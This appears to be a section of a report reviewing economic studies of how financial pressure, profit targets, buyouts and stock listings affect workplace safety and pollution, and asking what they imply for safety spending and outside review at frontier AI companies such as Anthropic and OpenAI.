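Outside reviewers can judge safety spending better when they see the evidence, but they can't always share it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, that evidence could help other developers move faster. A detailed safety budget might raise the same concern, because it could reveal which research a company considers promising. A yearly total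 for safety staff and compute, checked by an auditor against a published definition, would reveal much less.

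## Studies of other industries: how financial pressure affects safety

Frontier AI companies publish too little about their safety spending for outsiders to see whether it falls when money runs short. Economists have studied this question in factories, mines and airlines, where companies have to record injuries or accidents. They mostly measure harm instead of spending because, as Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) note in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, companies in these industries don't generally track what they spend on safety.

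### When money is scarce

Cohn and Wardlaw matched US government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, which avoids comparing a steelworks with an office. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation in the sample), injuries were 5.6% higher the next year. An average workplace, with 353 employees, has about 15 injuries a year, so the increase is a little under one injury. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day rose by 6.5%.

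Injuries had no relationship with the company's later debt, so it is unlikely that they caused the borrowing. But a company whose management got worse might both borrow more and neglect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow (%) | Main weakness |
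|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits gained cash | −8.7 | Unclear in one of two tests within industries |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due lost cash | −11.9 | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil producers' other businesses gained or lost cash | −8.4 | Only 19 oil producers |

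The three events affected mostly different companies, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results. The effect sizes are rough because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each company gained or lost. They also mention a study by Filer and Golbe (2003) that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. But that sample was small, and a company can cut spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

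Airline accidents follow a similar pattern. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents per million flights the following year, for example 3.17 instead of 3.42. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect better managers at some airlines. It seemed to come from the smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear effect, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely. However, the average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years, too few for Rose to rule out that profits mattered equally at airlines of every size.

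Lenders can add to the pressure. Loans often come with conditions, such as a limit on total debt, and breaking one gives lenders more power over the company's decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe after lenders stepped in, and attributes this to cost-cutting. Companies that break loan conditions are usually already in financial trouble, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the lenders.

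*COVID and workplace safety* (2022) found that when COVID-19 reached workplaces, a company's existing safety capabilities did more to limit infections than its ability to finance investment. A company that loses its safety specialists in a bad year could therefore remain exposed to new dangers even after its finances recover.

### Profit targets and booms

A company with plenty of money can still be under pressure from investors' expectations. Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can fall if it misses one. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast for late 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

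Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether companies meet analysts' earnings forecasts at the expense of safety. They used 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 US companies between 2002 and 2011, according to their article reposted by Metroforensics (2017). Companies that met or only just beat forecasts had about 12% more injuries than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The extra injuries coincided with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and with higher output per employee, which suggests that employees worked faster or longer.

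The effect was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So the effect seems to depend on how easily managers can ignore an injury. The main weakness is that narrowly meeting a forecast is only an indirect sign of pressure. Some companies that did so would have met the forecast without trying, while other companies tried hard and fell short.

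Airlines may also be least safe when their financial results are close to their targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% that an airline's financial results differed from its goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding, since airlines far below their targets should have been short of money and had more accidents. One possible explanation is that managers who are sure to miss a target have no reason to cut corners to reach it.

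Analysts may also make companies safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2022), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts could improve safety in most years and still tempt managers to neglect it when a company can only just meet a forecast.

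A boom creates a different kind of pressure, because stopping work for a safety check costs a mine more when the price of its metal is high. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term changes in world prices to study US metal mines. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, but when only a mine's cash flow increased, injuries fell. Money and demand usually rise together, and in these mines the harm from extra demand outweighed the benefit of extra money. The price changes were short, so the mines may not have had time to spend their gains on better equipment.

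### Private equity and pollution

If stock market pressure harms safety, companies should become safer when they leave the stock market. Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after it. Injuries fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the other workplaces, starting in the second year. Government inspectors also found violations less often, so the companies probably weren't just hiding injuries.

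Injuries fell less after buyouts with more debt, which fits the results on scarce money. They fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose large shareholders had traded often. This suggests that the buyouts relieved short-term pressure, but Cohn and colleagues call this conclusion speculative. Executives told them that the new owners also monitored operations more closely. And private equity firms may choose companies whose problems they know how to fix.

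*Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, which covers 56,000 Dutch employees, reports no evidence that buyouts harmed employees' health. But employees lost income and work, and those in poorer health lost far more.

Greenhouse gas emissions are a better measure of harm to outsiders. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared US companies between 2007 and 2016, controlling for industry, state and size. Private companies without a private equity owner emitted 33% less than listed companies, and 72% less in a separate dataset of the largest emitters. They also incurred fewer environmental penalties. Companies with private equity owners emitted about as much as listed ones.

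Private equity owners seem to reduce injuries but not pollution, perhaps because only injuries cost them much. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury lowers a company's value by about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. By contrast, most American companies paid nothing to emit carbon dioxide.

The pollution study is weaker evidence than the buyout study. Only 8.4% of the companies with emissions data were independent private companies, and 2.3% had private equity owners, so Shive and Forster could easily have missed a modest difference. They also compared different companies rather than the same company before and after a change of owner. The most common type of private energy company in their data was a cooperative, which belongs to its customers and has little in common with an AI developer.

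### After a stock market listing

Coal mines allow a closer comparison, because the same mine can pass from a private owner to a publicly listed one. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied 4,257 US mines. Under listed owners, violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while more dangerous violations did not clearly increase. Deaths rose by about one a year for every ten mines, compared with an average across the whole sample of one a year for every 45 mines. Miners also produced 13.2% more coal per hour.

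The listed owners apparently accepted more risks that seldom lead to an accident but can kill someone when they do. Gilje and Wittry found these changes only in years when coal prices were falling. They suggest that managers felt the most pressure to raise productivity in those years, because shareholders couldn't tell bad luck from bad management.

Only 68 of the 1,411 mine owners were ever publicly listed, and deaths are so rare that the size of the increase in deaths is uncertain. Listed companies may also have bought mines they already planned to work more intensively. Gilje and Wittry's 2022 revision keeps the main finding, but its summary no longer describes the decline in safety as dramatic.

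By contrast, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The injury rate was about 8% lower before adjusting for differences between the companies, according to the paper's online appendix. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to closer scrutiny of listed companies by the media and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

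Both findings could be true if listed companies take more care to prevent the harm that outsiders notice. Journalists can report an injury, but shareholders rarely hear about a risk that hasn't yet caused one. The two studies also cover different sets of companies, which could explain the difference instead.

Going public can also change what a company's researchers work on. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that applied to do so and then withdrew. The sample covered nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003, according to Andrews (2013). Companies often withdraw because the stock market falls soon after they apply, which has little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used these market movements to separate the effect of going public from other differences between the companies.

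In the five years after going public, companies produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but other patents cited theirs 40% less, a sign that the work was less original. Important inventors also became more likely to leave. Andrews reports that the decline in citations was larger at companies whose chief executive didn't also chair the board and so had less protection from investors.

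Patent citations don't measure safety, and a company with new money may sensibly put more effort into selling what it has already invented. But research on controlling future AI models also takes years to bring any benefit, if it ever does, so a stock market listing could weaken it in the same way.

### How raising money can both help and harm

A share sale can make a company safer or less safe, because it brings in cash but also creates new expectations to meet. If a manufacturer with 100 injuries a year listed its shares and used the proceeds to repay debt equal to 22% of its assets, injuries would fall to about 94, according to Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate. If the company then only just met analysts' forecasts, injuries would rise by 12%, to about 106, according to Caskey and Ozel's estimate.

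The company would be less safe than before it raised money, even though the money helped. In a year when it easily beat the forecasts, it would have 94 injuries and be safer than before. The two estimates come from different samples, so the totals are only illustrative. But a researcher who looked only at the company's debt, or only at its forecasts, would miss the effect of the other.

### Do the results apply to AI companies?

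Anthropic isn't short of money now, so the studies of profit targets and booms fit it better than those of scarce money. Since its listing, it has had to meet public investors' expectations. Its safety experiments also compete with paying customers for chips, as safety checks compete with production at a busy mine. The founders control most votes, so its managers are better protected than the chief executives Bernstein studied, but employees who own shares still care about the share price. OpenAI is making large losses, so the studies of scarce money are more relevant to it.

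The kinds of harm differ more than the companies' finances do:

| Harm | Frequency in these studies | Who suffers | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injury | About 4 per 100 employees a year | Employees | Higher pay, insurance and lost work |
| Airline accident | About 3 per million flights in the 1980s | Passengers and crew | Claims, damaged aircraft and lost customers |
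| Death in a coal mine | About 1 per 45 mines a year | Employees | Fines, claims and lost production |
| Greenhouse gases | Continuous | Mostly outsiders | Usually nothing |
| Severe AI failure | Not covered | Possibly millions of outsiders | At most the company's value, if victims can prove the cause |

Researchers could not study severe AI failures the way Caskey and Ozel studied injuries. Suppose a frontier AI company has a 1% chance of a severe failure each year, and pressure to meet a forecast raises that by 12%, to 1.12%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, researchers would need about 114,000 yearly records from companies under pressure and as many from companies that weren't, which would take five companies more than 45,000 years to produce.

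Researchers could count events that happen more often than accidents, as Rose did. US airlines reported 87 incidents per million flights between 1981 and 1986, about 29 times the accident rate. At small and medium-sized airlines, profits were much more clearly linked to incidents than to accidents. For AI, similar measures might include how often a model's safeguards fail and how often a company shortens tests before a release.

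But companies partly decide which incidents to report. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, and Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. An AI company that looks hard for problems could likewise appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

Outside checks are also weaker for AI companies than for coal mines. Inspectors must visit every underground coal mine in the US at least four times a year. Gilje and Wittry found that when a mine's assigned inspection office moved much further away, violations rose at mines owned by publicly traded companies but not at privately owned ones. Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own outside reviewers and can restrict what those reviewers publish. Financial pressure could therefore affect safety more at an AI company than at a mine.

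Managers may still be careful, whatever analysts expect, if they fear that a severe failure would destroy their company. But deaths rose in the coal mines even though each one was costly and public, which suggests that this fear may not be enough. If an AI company skips a safety test, shareholders see the extra revenue from an earlier release but not the risk the company took to earn it. The strangers whom an AI model might harm also can't bargain with its developer, whereas miners can at least join a union or ask for higher pay.
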